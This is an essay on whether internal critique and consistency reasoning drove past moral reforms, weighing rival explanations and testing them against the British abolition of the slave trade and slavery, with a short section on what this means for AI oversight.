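# How past moral reforms were achieved and whether internal critique drove them

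## What the question is and the terms it needs

A moral reform is the ending or large reduction of a practice that people once accepted and that most people now judge to have been wrong. The example philosophers use most is the abolition of slavery. Others are the end of dueling, of footbinding in China, of routine torture in European criminal trials, and of the rules that kept women from voting. Scholars disagree about what caused these changes, and especially about how much arguments contributed. People may have given up a practice because someone showed them that it conflicted with things they already believed, or for reasons that had little to do with argument.

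Slavery illustrates the difficulty. Three hundred years ago, one could find isolated people who condemned slavery, but society as a whole took it for granted, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson says in a 2014 *Interview by Simon Cushing*. The historian Robert Fogel, quoted in a report on British antislavery by the Sentience Institute, a research organization, slightly overstates this when he says slavery "stood above criticism for 3,000 years." Today the slave trade is illegal in every country, though slavery itself survives in newer forms, as the philosopher Julia Hermann notes in Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*. So something moved nearly everyone from one view to its opposite, and if the present view is right, it corrected an error.

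It did so without ground truth, meaning an independent correct answer against which one can check a judgment. A navigator who gets his longitude wrong eventually finds a coast where he expected open sea, but no planter ever encountered a comparable check on his judgment that slavery was acceptable.

### Internal critique

Internal critique is criticism of a practice that uses only beliefs and values its defenders already hold. In *What is Immanent Critique?*, Stahl (2013) gives the example of officials who see themselves as deeply concerned with human rights while their country's foreign policy disregards those rights. A critic can point out this inconsistency without introducing any values of her own. External critique, as Stahl uses the term, applies a standard that the critic considers valid regardless of what members of the society think.

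Two eighteenth-century feminists, Mary Wollstonecraft and Olympe de Gouges, show the difference. Both demanded that women receive an education. According to Fraser's *The Limits of Immanent Critique* (2023), Wollstonecraft appealed to standards her readers accepted, arguing that educated women make better wives and more sensible mothers. De Gouges argued that women are men's equals, which asked her society to adopt a standard it did not have. Wollstonecraft's approach is attractive because her readers were already inclined to treat good motherhood as a reason to act, whereas a critic whose standard means nothing to her audience gives them no such reason. But her argument leaves the old standard in place and, taken alone, is no objection to a society that values women only as wives and mothers.

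Hegel and Marx hoped for something more ambitious, which philosophers call immanent critique, where the critic starts from a society's own norms, shows that they are self-defeating, and develops new norms out of the failure. In a meritocracy, an internal critic complains that birth still counts for more than talent, while an immanent critic argues that it always will, because successful parents pass their advantages on, and that the ideal itself therefore has to change. Fraser doubts that the method can work. The historical question needs only the narrower notion of internal critique, since it concerns what critics achieved by appealing to beliefs people already held.

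Even the narrower notion has unclear boundaries, because many real arguments combine values with factual claims. Wollstonecraft claimed that education makes better mothers, and a reader might have shared all her values and still doubted that. A critique is strictly internal when the defender of a practice already holds every premise. If he first had to learn a fact, that fact deserves part of the credit. Pressure such as a boycott can work without giving anyone a new premise, because it makes the practice more expensive to continue.

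### Three beliefs that cannot all stand

A consistency argument is an internal critique showing that two or more of a person's moral beliefs cannot all stand, or that the person is judging like cases differently. Consider a man of the late eighteenth century who believes the following, with "men" in the period's sense of human beings:

1. All men have a right to liberty.
2. Africans are men.
3. Enslaving Africans is permissible.

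The first two beliefs imply that Africans have a right to liberty. Enslaving someone who has a right to liberty is not permissible, since that is more or less what the right means. So enslaving Africans is not permissible. This contradicts the third belief, so at least one of the three must be false.

Any two of them, however, fit together perfectly well. Better (or worse), any two serve as premises of a valid argument against the one left over:

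| He keeps | He gives up | His resulting view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | Enslaving Africans is wrong |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | Africans are not men |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | Only some men have a right to liberty |

The three arguments are equally valid. An abolitionist offers the first, expecting it to persuade, but his listener can use the same inconsistency to argue for either of the other two conclusions. The listener can also deny that there is a contradiction, a response the table leaves out. The contradiction depends on an unstated step, that if people have a right to liberty, enslaving them is wrong. A defender of slavery can attack that step by claiming that people forfeit the right, for instance through capture in war. Consistency arguments often depend on a step like this, and a person who wants to keep his practice has reason to look for it. How slavery's American defenders actually resolved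 the inconsistency is a matter of historical record.

Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, explains why logic has so little to contribute here. Principles of logic are about what follows from what, not what to believe. Someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, need not go on to believe q, because q may be absurd, in which case it makes more sense to give up one of the premises. Harman thinks that even the rule "avoid inconsistency" has exceptions. A person who sees no easy way to fix a contradiction, and lacks the time or ability to work out the best one, may reasonably live with it and keep it isolated. Harman was thinking of paradoxes, but the description would also fit a slaveholder who admired declarations of rights and kept them out of his thoughts about the plantation. Still, inconsistency is not harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status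 of Logic* gives the example of someone who believes that Ann is at the concert or the museum, yet disbelieves that she is at either. The tension between those beliefs is a reason to revise them, but it is not evidence of where Ann is.

Something else must determine which belief a person gives up. Harman holds that people revising their views try to change as little as possible, make their views more coherent, and satisfy their desires. If the planter reasons this way, the prospects for abolition look poor. Law, credit and inherited habit depend on his third belief, so giving it up would disturb a great deal, and he badly wants to keep it. He could instead qualify an abstract sentence about all men and lose almost nothing.

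The philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell are more hopeful. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden 2024) summarizes Kumar and Campbell's theory before criticizing it. In this theory, a person notices that she has judged two cases differently although she sees no morally relevant difference between them. She dislikes the inconsistency and revises whichever judgment is less tenable. Suppose she condemns North African corsairs for enslaving English sailors but approves of English captains who carry off Africans. She may come to condemn both, excuse both, or look for a morally relevant difference. Kumar and Campbell hold that such revisions tend toward greater inclusion and equality when people have accurate beliefs about the world and the people in it. In the three-belief case, accuracy does help to rule out rejecting the second belief, since Africans are plainly human,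 but it is less clear how it would rule out rejecting the first.

Reflective equilibrium has the same gap. It is the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. The planter can reach it too, by restricting the right to liberty and adjusting his other opinions until his views are as coherent as the abolitionist's.

### What else might have done the correcting

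Consistency arguments are one of several possible explanations for past moral reforms. The examples below only illustrate the ideas. Historians dispute whether anything like them moved large numbers of people.

- Consistency arguments: a planter who has toasted the equality of all men thinks about the words and frees his slaves.
- New facts: a merchant's wife learns how captives travel in the hold of a slave ship and stops believing that the trade is humane.
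- Changed interests: a party gives workers the vote because it expects them to vote for it. An interest explanation is the claim that a reform came because the practice stopped paying, or reform began to pay, for those with power.
- Expanded sympathy, which is coming to feel for people or animals whose suffering one had ignored: a reader of a former slave's memoir grieves over the sale of a child.
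- Honor: gentlemen stop fighting duels once a duel makes a man look ridiculous.
- Contention, meaning disruptive collective action, such as revolts, boycotts and mass protest, by which people press a moral claim: enslaved workers burn the cane fields and refuse to go back.

The last item has strong advocates among philosophers. Anderson (2015) argues from the history of American abolitionism that traditional philosophical arguments, including the Golden Rule, did little to counter biases entrenched by racism and inequality, and that correcting such biases takes contention. Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, treats social movements as a form of moral inquiry that produces knowledge about justice as well as political results. Neither view implies that protesters are always right. In her interview, Anderson acknowledges that social movements are not inherently progressive and asks what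 distinguishes those that lead to moral learning. Part of her answer is whether a movement counteracts the moral biases of the powerful.

The candidate causes also occur together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Anderson's own example is the rapid change in attitudes toward gay people in the United States. Activists organized and made coming out a central part of their strategy, so parents and co-workers learned a new fact about someone they already loved or trusted. One could attribute the change to contention, information, sympathy, or a consistency argument that each family worked through at home, and each explanation would be partly right.

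### Beliefs, practices and two kinds of cause

A moral reform is a change in what people do. Changes in what they believe may come earlier, later or hardly at all. A government can ban a practice that most of its subjects still approve of, and people can go on for decades doing something they disapprove of. In the usual picture, belief changes first. Hermann attributes this picture to earlier work by Moody-Adams, in which lawmakers, teachers, doctors and others typically build a new moral insight into institutions. Hermann objects that drafting laws and trying out policies is part of how a society gains the insight, and that some of the changes involved come from expediency or enlightened self-interest, with no thought of justice. She thinks beliefs and practices change each other. If she is right, we can learn little about why a practice was abolished from the fact that many people condemned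 it afterward.

The evidence for the two sorts of change also differs. Laws, parliamentary votes and shipping records document practices over centuries. Systematic opinion surveys began only in the twentieth century, so for the older reforms nobody can say very precisely what ordinary people believed or when they changed their minds.

Where beliefs did change, reasoning may have caused the change directly or indirectly. Rehren and Blunden call it a direct cause if it persuades enough individuals that their changes of mind add up to a change in the society. It is an indirect cause if it persuades only a few, and the new belief then spreads by other means, such as the prestige of those who hold it, legal and economic pressure, or conformity. For example, a dozen members of a congregation might conclude, after long argument, that no Christian may own slaves, then win control of its affairs and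 expel slaveholders. A generation later, everyone in the congregation might reject slavery, though argument persuaded very few of them. Most reject it because their neighbors do, so the rejection has become a social norm, meaning a rule people follow because others in their group follow it and expect them to.

Public opinion can shift even when no one changes their mind, because older generations die and younger ones with different views take their place. This is called cohort replacement. Survey totals look the same whether the young absorbed their views from arguments, schoolteachers or television.

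Rehren and Blunden ask how many minds reasoning must change to count as an important direct cause, using the decline of homophobia in North America and Western Europe as their example. Reasoning perhaps qualifies if it was the main cause of a tenth of the individual changes, but perhaps not if it was the main cause of only half a percent. They settle for a looser test of whether the change would have been noticeably slower or would have stalled without moral reasoning.

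### Why AI researchers care

People who train AI systems face a version of the planter's problem. An overseer is the person or group whose judgments developers use to train or check a system. Developers can often check a computer program by running it, but when the question is whether an answer is fair or cruel, they may have only the overseer's verdict. *Scalable oversight* means supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills, a definition that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) takes from Bowman and colleagues. Existing procedures mostly divide a hard question into easier ones, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that they assume a single human can judge each piece clearly and correctly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a "dependency trap" in which people want AI to help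 where expert judgment is unreliable, but need human judgment to know whether the help is any good. Errors of value make the trap worse. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues argued in *ProgressGym* (2024) that training on human preferences absorbs the moral blind spots of the day and may lock them in, whereas in the past changes such as abolition worked against lock-in. If such systems had existed in 1700, one trained on respectable opinion would have approved of slavery and passed every test of agreement with its overseers. When the overseer's judgments are the standard, errors in the overseer's values can be found only by checking those judgments against one another. As the three beliefs show, such a check can detect a conflict without revealing which judgment is mistaken. It therefore matters whether internal critique was ever enough to achieve reform. If reform usually needed revolts and boycotts,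 a procedure that only compares an overseer's judgments with one another may leave out what brought reform about.

### What calling a change a correction assumes

Speaking of moral errors and corrections assumes a moral standard by which the later state of affairs is better than the earlier one. *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), lists the views this assumption excludes: that there are no moral values, that nobody can know anything about them, and the kind of relativism that makes right and wrong a matter for each individual. The assumption does not require a complete moral theory, since rival theories agree in condemning slavery. It also does not require settling the dispute over moral realism, the view that moral truths hold independently of what anyone thinks, because people on both sides can say that slavery's defenders were mistaken.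 "Better" is a comparison, so someone can think the present is better than the past and still think it is bad.

The Blog of the APA essay treats very wide agreement as good but defeasible evidence of which side in a moral disagreement was mistaken, much as it would be evidence of the time of a meeting. Agreement alone is not enough, because three centuries ago the same test would have favored slavery. We also need what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a theory of error, an account of why the other side went wrong. Slavery has an obvious one, since its defenders were largely people who profited from it or held false beliefs about race. Such an account is harder to give for other changes. In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, 94% of respondents in Sweden and 7% in Nigeria said that society should accept homosexuality, so anyone who calls growing acceptance a correction needs to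 give the other side an argument and cannot simply point to a consensus.

Judging the past by present convictions assumes those convictions are right. In the abstract of her lecture *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), Anderson proposes to evaluate how the change came about instead. If a society changed its norms through learning or discovery, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. She names two such processes, the reduction of bias and "experiments in living," in which people try out a different way of arranging their relations. A parliament that gave up the slave trade only because sugar had stopped being profitable would have reached the right answer by luck. On this approach, the causes of a reform are therefore part of the evidence that it was an improvement.

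## Rival explanations of moral reform and how to test them

The best-known theory that reasoning drives moral reform is Peter Singer's. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer, an Australian philosopher, argued that human concern began with kin and tribe and that reasoning extended it to outsiders. A man who defends his conduct to his neighbors has to give reasons that do not depend on who he is, and it is then hard, though not impossible, for him to explain why those reasons should apply only within his village. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Sauer quotes in *Moral Teleology*, notes that the argument needs a further premise, that there is no morally significant difference between members of the tribe and outsiders. Logic alone does not supply that premise. May, in *Moral Progress for Better Apes*, also finds it unclear exactly how Singer's circle grows.

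### Consistency reasoning

Kumar and Campbell propose a more definite mechanism, which they call consistency reasoning. Their main example, retold in Paulo's *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (2019), comes from Norway under German occupation. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter on the run, collapsed snow-blind at a family's door. The mother admired him but concluded that they would have to give him up, since the Germans would murder the whole family if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. The thought of that family surrendering Marius repelled her, and she could find no morally relevant difference between the two young men. The family decided to save Jan.

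The mother's two verdicts were inconsistent in a practical sense, because she could not have acted on both if the two cases had been the same case. They did not contradict each other, since they concerned different people. Paulo divides the process into five steps, using Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond. Most people think they must save the child even if it ruins a new suit, but they also think they may spend money on luxuries when it could feed a starving child abroad.

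1. Intuition gives a quick verdict on each case.
2. Conscious thought registers that the cases look alike and the verdicts differ, and may suggest a difference that would explain this, such as distance.
3. Intuition tests the suggestion. If distance seems morally irrelevant, the person feels the inconsistency as uncomfortable and wants to get rid of it.
4. She revises whichever verdict now seems less tenable, or she looks for another difference.
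5. If she finds one, she tries it on a new pair of cases, and the process starts again.

She might object, for instance, that many other people could feed the starving child, whereas only she can reach the pond. Singer answered by imagining other people standing around the pond and doing nothing. If she still thinks she must wade in, this difference doesn't justify treating the two cases differently either.

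The method works only when the reasoner sees the cases as alike. Jan was a fellow Norwegian, and Paulo points out that the same reasoning might have ended differently if the family had seen Jan as an outsider. Slaveholders usually did see the people they enslaved as outsiders. Kumar and Campbell answer that better factual beliefs change which cases people see as alike. Rehren and Blunden sort these beliefs into two kinds: beliefs about what people are like (women can excel in high positions) and beliefs about what they suffer (racism does many black people great harm).

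May describes how this works in Kumar and Campbell's account of gay rights. Because sexual orientation is easy to hide and varies within every sort of family, coming out affected people almost everywhere. Someone with a gay relative could reject that person, find a relevant difference, or accept gay people in general, and love made the first two difficult. Acceptance then changed laws and churches, which encouraged more people to come out, which changed more minds. May adds that if gay people had not already been trusted and loved in so many communities, people might have resolved the inconsistency by rejecting them instead. So even in one of the theory's best cases, the direction of change depended largely on existing attachments, not on accurate beliefs alone.

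### What a causal claim needs

Rehren and Blunden find two lines of argument for the claim that reasoning causes moral progress, and they think both fail. The general line, as they call it, is that reasoning powerfully changes moral beliefs and so is a plausible cause of reform. Kumar and Campbell cite three papers as evidence for this, all on how the order in which people read two dilemmas affects their judgments. Small effects might still add up over the years if people reason about moral questions fairly often and each change lasts, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that measures either condition.

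The specific line of argument starts from a particular reform, such as the abolition of slavery. Its defenders have to show that something other than reasoning, usually better information or public speeches, changed many people's moral views, and that it did so by making them reason. To establish that one thing caused another, they need to show that the two correlate, that the supposed cause came first, and that no third factor produced both.

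Even a correlation between factual beliefs and moral change is hard to establish. Kumar and Campbell mostly show that people had better access to the facts, but people don't always learn what is available to them. The internet has put a great deal of science within reach, yet average scientific knowledge has barely moved. It also matters whose beliefs changed. In a town of a hundred people, forty might learn over twenty years what happens on slave ships, and forty might turn against the slave trade. These may be the same forty people, or those who learned the facts may have been unmoved while a different forty followed their minister. The totals are the same either way, but only the first possibility would support the theory, because reasoning happens inside individuals. Historians of the older reforms seldom have more than totals, if they have even those.

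It is also hard to establish whether a supposed cause of reform came before the change in attitudes. People who have contact with another group tend to be less prejudiced against it, but this may be because contact reduces prejudice or because people who have lost their prejudice seek contact. It is similarly unclear whether speeches for reform helped bring it about, since many of the speakers may have joined a cause that was already winning.

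A moral reform and its apparent cause may also both result from a third factor. Rehren and Blunden imagine a researcher who finds more lung cancer among people who carry a phone in their breast pocket, and then notices that many of them do so because their other pockets are full of cigarettes. Prosperity could be a shared cause of this kind in a moral reform. People who worry less about their own living may become both more curious about others and more generous toward them, without the curiosity causing the generosity. Education, an open temperament and pressure to conform could also be shared causes.

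Even if a historian proved that new information changed people's moral views, she would still have to show that reasoning caused the change, because news of suffering also arouses pity, guilt and anger. Kumar and Campbell treat contact between groups as a major source of new facts, but Rehren and Blunden cite a review which found that contact worked mainly by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy, and that knowledge seemed to matter less.

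They conclude that this specific line of inquiry cannot proceed for now, because the necessary data do not exist for any historical case they know of. Rehren (2025), in *On the Uses and Abuses of Psychological Research in Moral Philosophy*, extends the complaint to a possible crisis for philosophy that draws on empirical findings. The argument is strong, but it shows that we don't know what reasoning did, not that reasoning did nothing. It also concerns reasoning only as a direct cause. Reasoning as an indirect cause is easier to investigate, because a committee of twelve may have left letters and minutes, while nobody can recover the thoughts of a nation. The rival explanations must also meet the three requirements. Someone who credits falling profits has to show that profits fell first, and that the same upheaval did not separately ruin the trade and change public opinion.

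### Slow and social reasoning

Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, defend the theory, though they cite Rehren and Blunden only in passing. They think pessimists caricature reasoning as someone reading an argument, considering it alone, and either changing her mind or not. They define reasoning as rule-governed inference from one set of beliefs to another. It can be unconscious, it can take years, and it works best among people who trust each other. Their example is Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a Kansas congregation notorious for picketing soldiers' funerals with signs denouncing gay people. She spent years arguing with strangers on Twitter, became friends with some of them, and left the church in 2012. She says she needed their kindness before she would listen, but might never have changed her views without their arguments.

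This gives Kumar and May an answer to Kwame Anthony Appiah, who observes that the arguments against dueling and footbinding were familiar long before either practice ended. They reply that moral arguments take many years to have an effect. Nigel Pleasants holds that argument could not end slavery until wage labor offered an alternative, and Kumar and May reply that considering alternatives is part of reasoning. They also count social proof as reasoning, in which a person treats other people's behavior as evidence. For example, a visitor to a strange city who picks a crowded café over an empty one is inferring that the food is better there. Even a bad excuse may do some good in the long run. Sauer points out that if a man says women must stay out of politics for their own protection, his reason can be used against him once it becomes clear that excluding women leaves them less safe.

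Much of this is plausible as psychology, but it makes the theory considerably harder to refute. The theory now allows for a long gap between argument and reform, which used to count against it. Conformity, which used to be a competing explanation, can now count as reasoning. According to Rehren and Blunden, Kumar and Campbell expressly left the influence of prestigious people out of their model. Kumar and May count copying prestigious people as reasoning if the copier takes their behavior as evidence, and they admit that it is often an open question whether he does. If every rival cause turns out to be a kind of reasoning, no historical finding could count against the theory, so none could support it either.

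The theory becomes testable again if its defenders say beforehand what would distinguish reasoning from other motives, such as wanting to fit in. Someone who stops eating meat because she takes her friends' example as evidence should reconsider if she learns that they were misinformed, and until then should avoid meat even when she eats alone. If she only wants to fit in, she should avoid meat with her friends but eat it at home. Researchers could test these predictions on living people, but could hardly do so for eighteenth-century sugar buyers.

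Social proof also makes it harder to tell whether internal critique drove reform. It gives people a new premise about what others do, and drawing a conclusion from that premise may be reasoning, but it is not internal critique.

### When an alternative comes into view

Blunden, one of the two critics, has since developed a theory that gives arguments a more limited role. In *It's Only Natural!* (2025), he takes up an idea he finds in Pleasants, Anderson and others, which he calls denaturalization. He argues that people tolerate a practice they know to be cruel because they overestimate how much they would lose by giving it up. When they see a working alternative, their estimate becomes more accurate, and old moral arguments start to have an effect.

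Blunden models institutions as conventions. Suppose two players each choose between A, the existing practice, and B, the alternative. If both choose A, each gets 1. If both choose B, each gets x, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. When x is greater than 1, both would do better if they both chose B, but neither gains by switching alone. Whether they try to switch together depends on what they believe about x. If they think it is close to zero, they will expect reform to be ruinous, and moral criticism will have little effect. Seeing B work somewhere else can correct this mistake. In the case of slavery, Blunden counts only free people as players, because the losses that held back reform were the ones free people expected to suffer.

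Denaturalization does not guarantee reform. Someone still has to make the moral case, and the alternative has to actually be tolerable, since accurate beliefs about a disastrous alternative would only entrench the practice. The people whose estimates of the alternative improve must also include those with the power to change the law. If they are too optimistic, they may carry out a reform on false hopes, and Blunden expects a backlash when the drawbacks appear.

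He regards the psychological evidence as preliminary. Some of it comes from New Guinea, where the elders of a community called Ilahita copied the rituals and institutions of the Abelam, an expanding people, because they believed these had produced the Abelam's military success. People therefore seem to compare their own institutions with their neighbors', but their comparisons may be inaccurate, because groups that copy a successful neighbor often cannot tell which of its customs produced the success.

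Sauer describes the belief shock, a different way a fact can end a practice. People may follow a norm that few of them like because each thinks the others approve of it. When they learn publicly that this is false, the norm can collapse quickly, even though nobody has heard a new argument against the practice itself.

### What each explanation predicts

The historical record can still provide evidence against some explanations. Historians can often find out when the arguments appeared, who changed their minds first, whether those who profited from the practice converted while it was still profitable, and whether reform came where arguments were strong but conditions for reform were poor. Conditions are poor when the practice is still profitable, no alternative is in sight, and the people it wrongs cannot organize. The table shows what we would expect to find if each driver acted alone.

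| Driver | When the arguments appeared | Who changed first | Whether profiteers converted while it paid | Reform in poor conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency arguments | Shortly before minds changed | People who heard them and held the premises | Some, at their own expense | Yes |
| New facts | Any time; change followed the facts | The newly informed | Some, once informed | Yes, if the facts got out |
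| Changed interests | Any time; change followed the money | Those with most to gain from reform | No | No |
| Expanded sympathy | Any time; change followed vivid accounts of suffering | People who met or read about the victims | Some, through personal ties | Yes, if such accounts spread |
| Honor | Any time; change followed ridicule | People anxious for respect | Yes, if the practice cost them respect | Yes, if it had become shameful |
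| Contention | Any time; change followed disruption | Those facing the disruption | Seldom; they gave way first | No |

When reform comes long after the arguments for it were first made, the delay counts against the simple view that consistency arguments drive reform. The delay does little to identify the true cause, because every other explanation allows for it, as does Kumar and May's version of the consistency view. Their version would also change the "yes" in the last column to something like "seldom, without trust and workable alternatives," which makes its prediction hard to distinguish from those of its rivals. Its prediction that people with trusted friends on the other side will change first is still fairly distinctive, although we would expect much the same if sympathy drove reform.

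The conversion of people who profited from a practice is more informative than the conversion of people who did not. A planter who freed his slaves while sugar was booming is evidence against explaining reform by economic interest, and a few hundred such planters would be much stronger evidence. Their conversion would not by itself show that argument persuaded them, since they might have acted from pity or concern for their reputations.

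Reform in poor conditions would be the best evidence that arguments can succeed without much help. Conversely, if a society had a workable alternative and little money at stake, but the practice continued and nobody made the moral case against it, that would suggest that arguments were necessary, though not sufficient. Blunden's theory predicts that reform would fail in both situations, because it requires both an alternative and a moral case.

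Evidence about who changed first needs particular caution because historians know most about early converts who left diaries, pamphlets and letters. People who write down their reasons are probably more inclined to reason than their neighbors. A servant who stopped taking sugar because the thought of it sickened her is less likely to have left a record.

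## How Britain abolished the slave trade and slavery

Britain was the leading slave-trading nation when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. In 1833 Parliament voted to free the slaves in the colonies. The campaigns left petitions, votes and trade accounts, so historians can test rival explanations of moral reform more closely here than for most other reforms. They have disagreed about the results since the 1940s.

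### From Quaker protests to emancipation

Isolated writers had called for an end to slavery long before anyone organized against it. The Open University names Jean Bodin in the 1570s and Antonio Vieira in the 1650s. In 1688 a few Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, objected in writing that slaveholding broke the Golden Rule, but other Quakers went on owning slaves for generations. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change* how the objectors eventually won. Quakers were hostile to violence, which slavery depended on, and uneasy about the wealth it produced. They also had no fixed creed and made more room for dissenters than other churches did. Purists could therefore argue that slaveholding was un-Quaker, and giving up slaves became a kind of purity test. This internal critique worked on people who had to give up their own slaves, though nobody knows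 how many it persuaded and how many merely complied.

In 1772 James Somerset, an enslaved man whose master had brought him to England and then tried to ship him to Jamaica, won his freedom in court. The judge, Lord Mansfield, decided only that a master could not force a slave out of the country, but many people took him to mean that nobody could be a slave on English soil. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, repeats this reading. The ruling did nothing for slaves in the colonies. In 1783 Mansfield heard an insurance case about the *Zong*, a ship whose crew had thrown 133 Africans overboard, and remarked that the case was the same as if they had been horses. *Ending the Slave Trade* (Morgan, 2010) notes that the House of Commons received the first Quaker petition for abolition that year and dismissed it.

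In 1787 campaigners founded a committee in London to coordinate the movement. They targeted the slave trade, expecting slavery to die out once the supply of captives stopped. Quakers and other Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England) did most of the organizing and raised most of the money, but the public leaders, Thomas Clarkson and, in Parliament, William Wilberforce, were Anglicans. Clarkson went to Bristol and Liverpool to question sailors and collect shackles. Soon afterward the campaigners published a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people laid out in its hold. Clarkson said it made an "instantaneous impression of horror."

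Abolitionists sent Parliament 102 petitions in 1788. After the Commons rejected abolition in 1791, they sent 519 more with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the country's adult men. Many supporters also gave up West Indian sugar. In 1792 the Commons voted for gradual abolition, but the House of Lords let the measure lapse. Then war with revolutionary France and a slave revolt in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, made reform look dangerous, and abolition bills repeatedly failed until 1805. A new government took office in 1806. That May, Parliament ended the trade to colonies recently captured from France, and in February 1807 it voted to end the whole trade. The act received royal assent on 25 March.

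Slavery persisted after Britain abolished the slave trade, and planters treated their slaves no better than before. In 1823 the abolitionists began a second campaign, this time for emancipation. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many middle-class Dissenters. The following year, petitions for emancipation carried nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain. Parliament then passed an emancipation act covering more than 800,000 enslaved people. It required them to serve several more years as unpaid "apprentices" and gave their owners £20 million, about 5 percent of GDP according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The enslaved people received no compensation. Another round of petitions ended apprenticeship in August 1838.

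### Whether slavery had stopped paying

The classic argument that economic interest drove abolition comes from Eric Williams, a historian who later led Trinidad and Tobago. His *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) argued that the West Indian plantations had been losing their value to Britain for decades, and that Britain gave up the slave trade and then slavery mainly for that reason. Historians call this the decline thesis. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) disputed it, arguing that Britain destroyed a healthy part of its own economy.

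The trade figures mostly support Drescher. Planters suffered during and after the American war, but Morgan reports that the British slave system then recovered and kept growing until 1807, when the British Caribbean produced about 60 percent of the world's sugar and half its coffee. Kaufmann and Pape put British West Indian sugar at about 4 percent of Britain's national income in 1805–06. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and that share was rising.

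The decline thesis still has defenders, so Kaufmann and Pape go too far in calling it discredited. Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, himself lists historians who still dissent, including David Ryden, whose version is harder to refute because it requires only a slump. An archived report by Animal Charity Evaluators, which the organization no longer considers up to its standard, sets out the argument. The revolt in Saint-Domingue crippled Europe's largest sugar supplier, and by 1795 sugar prices had risen nearly 30 percent. British planters borrowed to expand, foreign planters expanded too, and the resulting glut ruined many of them. By 1799 owners had sold 100 of Jamaica's 830 estates for debt, and creditors were pursuing another 115. The report concludes that the slump may have helped the bill through the Lords but cannot explain the movement behind it. The sugar boycott also seems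 to have done little economic damage to plantations, since sugar prices rose in the years after it began.

A glut gives established producers a reason to keep newcomers out. Morgan finds that some planters on the older islands wanted to do this because a ban on importing slaves would raise the value of those they already owned and slow the growth of newer colonies such as Demerara. In 1801 an attorney in Barbados said he would as soon advise throwing money into the sea as buying Africans. So a few slaveholders stood to gain from the act of 1807. If interests alone had driven the reform, we would expect these slaveholders to have led it, but they did not. Some early supporters expected to lose by abolition, including 769 cutlers in Sheffield who petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 while acknowledging that ending it would reduce their exports to Africa.

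### What abolition cost Britain

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year for sixty years. They add up eight kinds of loss, each expressed as a yearly average for 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
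| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Sugar shipping | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Total as published | 1.78 |

The eight lines actually add up to 1.95. The article does not explain the difference or show the calculation behind each line. More seriously, most of the total is income Britain might have earned if it had kept trading in slaves and its colonies had kept growing. Someone who agrees with Williams that the colonies were in decline would reduce those lines sharply. The estimate therefore cannot refute him, because it is based on the assumption that he was wrong about the decline.

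The government's spending is less open to dispute. The naval effort and the compensation equaled 0.14 percent of national income, or 0.22 percent with the lost customs revenue. By Kaufmann and Pape's own figures, rich countries gave on average 0.23 percent in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996. On this narrower count, British antislavery cost about as much as modern foreign aid, not eight times as much. It was still a real sacrifice, since about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly of disease, and officials in 1833 expected the compensation to require a 4 percent rise in taxes for ten years.

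What people eventually paid is also poor evidence of their motives in 1807, because they could not have known the amount then. Parliament's later votes on the naval patrols off West Africa are more informative. Marginal Revolution summarizes a study of these patrols by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. At their height, the patrols took up more than 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet. Britain gained nothing from them economically, and some members of Parliament tried to end them. Gwee and Tan find that ideology was the main factor explaining who voted to keep them.

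Kaufmann and Pape add that politicians had an electoral reason to oppose slavery. After 1832 Dissenters made up about 21 percent of the electorate, more than the usual gap between the two main parties, and they cared intensely about slavery. Even a politician who was indifferent to slavery could see that opposing the Dissenters was risky. In 1841 a government that proposed to let in foreign, slave-grown sugar on equal terms fell after thirty-three of its own members deserted it. In a sense this explains reform by politicians' self-interest, but reform won votes only because so many voters wanted it, and the explanation doesn't cover why they did.

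The historian David Brion Davis pointed to a different sort of interest, arguing that antislavery indirectly made wage labor and early capitalism look legitimate. Sinha writes in *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism* that this argument has had a lasting influence on the field. A mill owner could sincerely hate slavery and also benefit from a contrast that made his workers look free. Working-class radicals complained at the time that middle-class abolitionists cared more about slaves in the Caribbean than about "slaves" in English factories. Davis's argument may help explain why the cause appealed to employers, but it explains little about the Sheffield cutlers.

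### What was new in the 1780s

According to Kaufmann and Pape, most Britons by the middle of the eighteenth century thought slavery violated a basic right to liberty, yet hardly anyone was prepared to act on that belief before the early 1780s. Lack of moral argument was therefore not the obstacle. Brown's *Moral Capital* is largely about this gap between belief and action. People who learned about the slave trade were often horrified and then went on with their lives, which Brown thinks is what people usually do. This is hard to reconcile with the view that showing people an inconsistency is enough to make them remove it.

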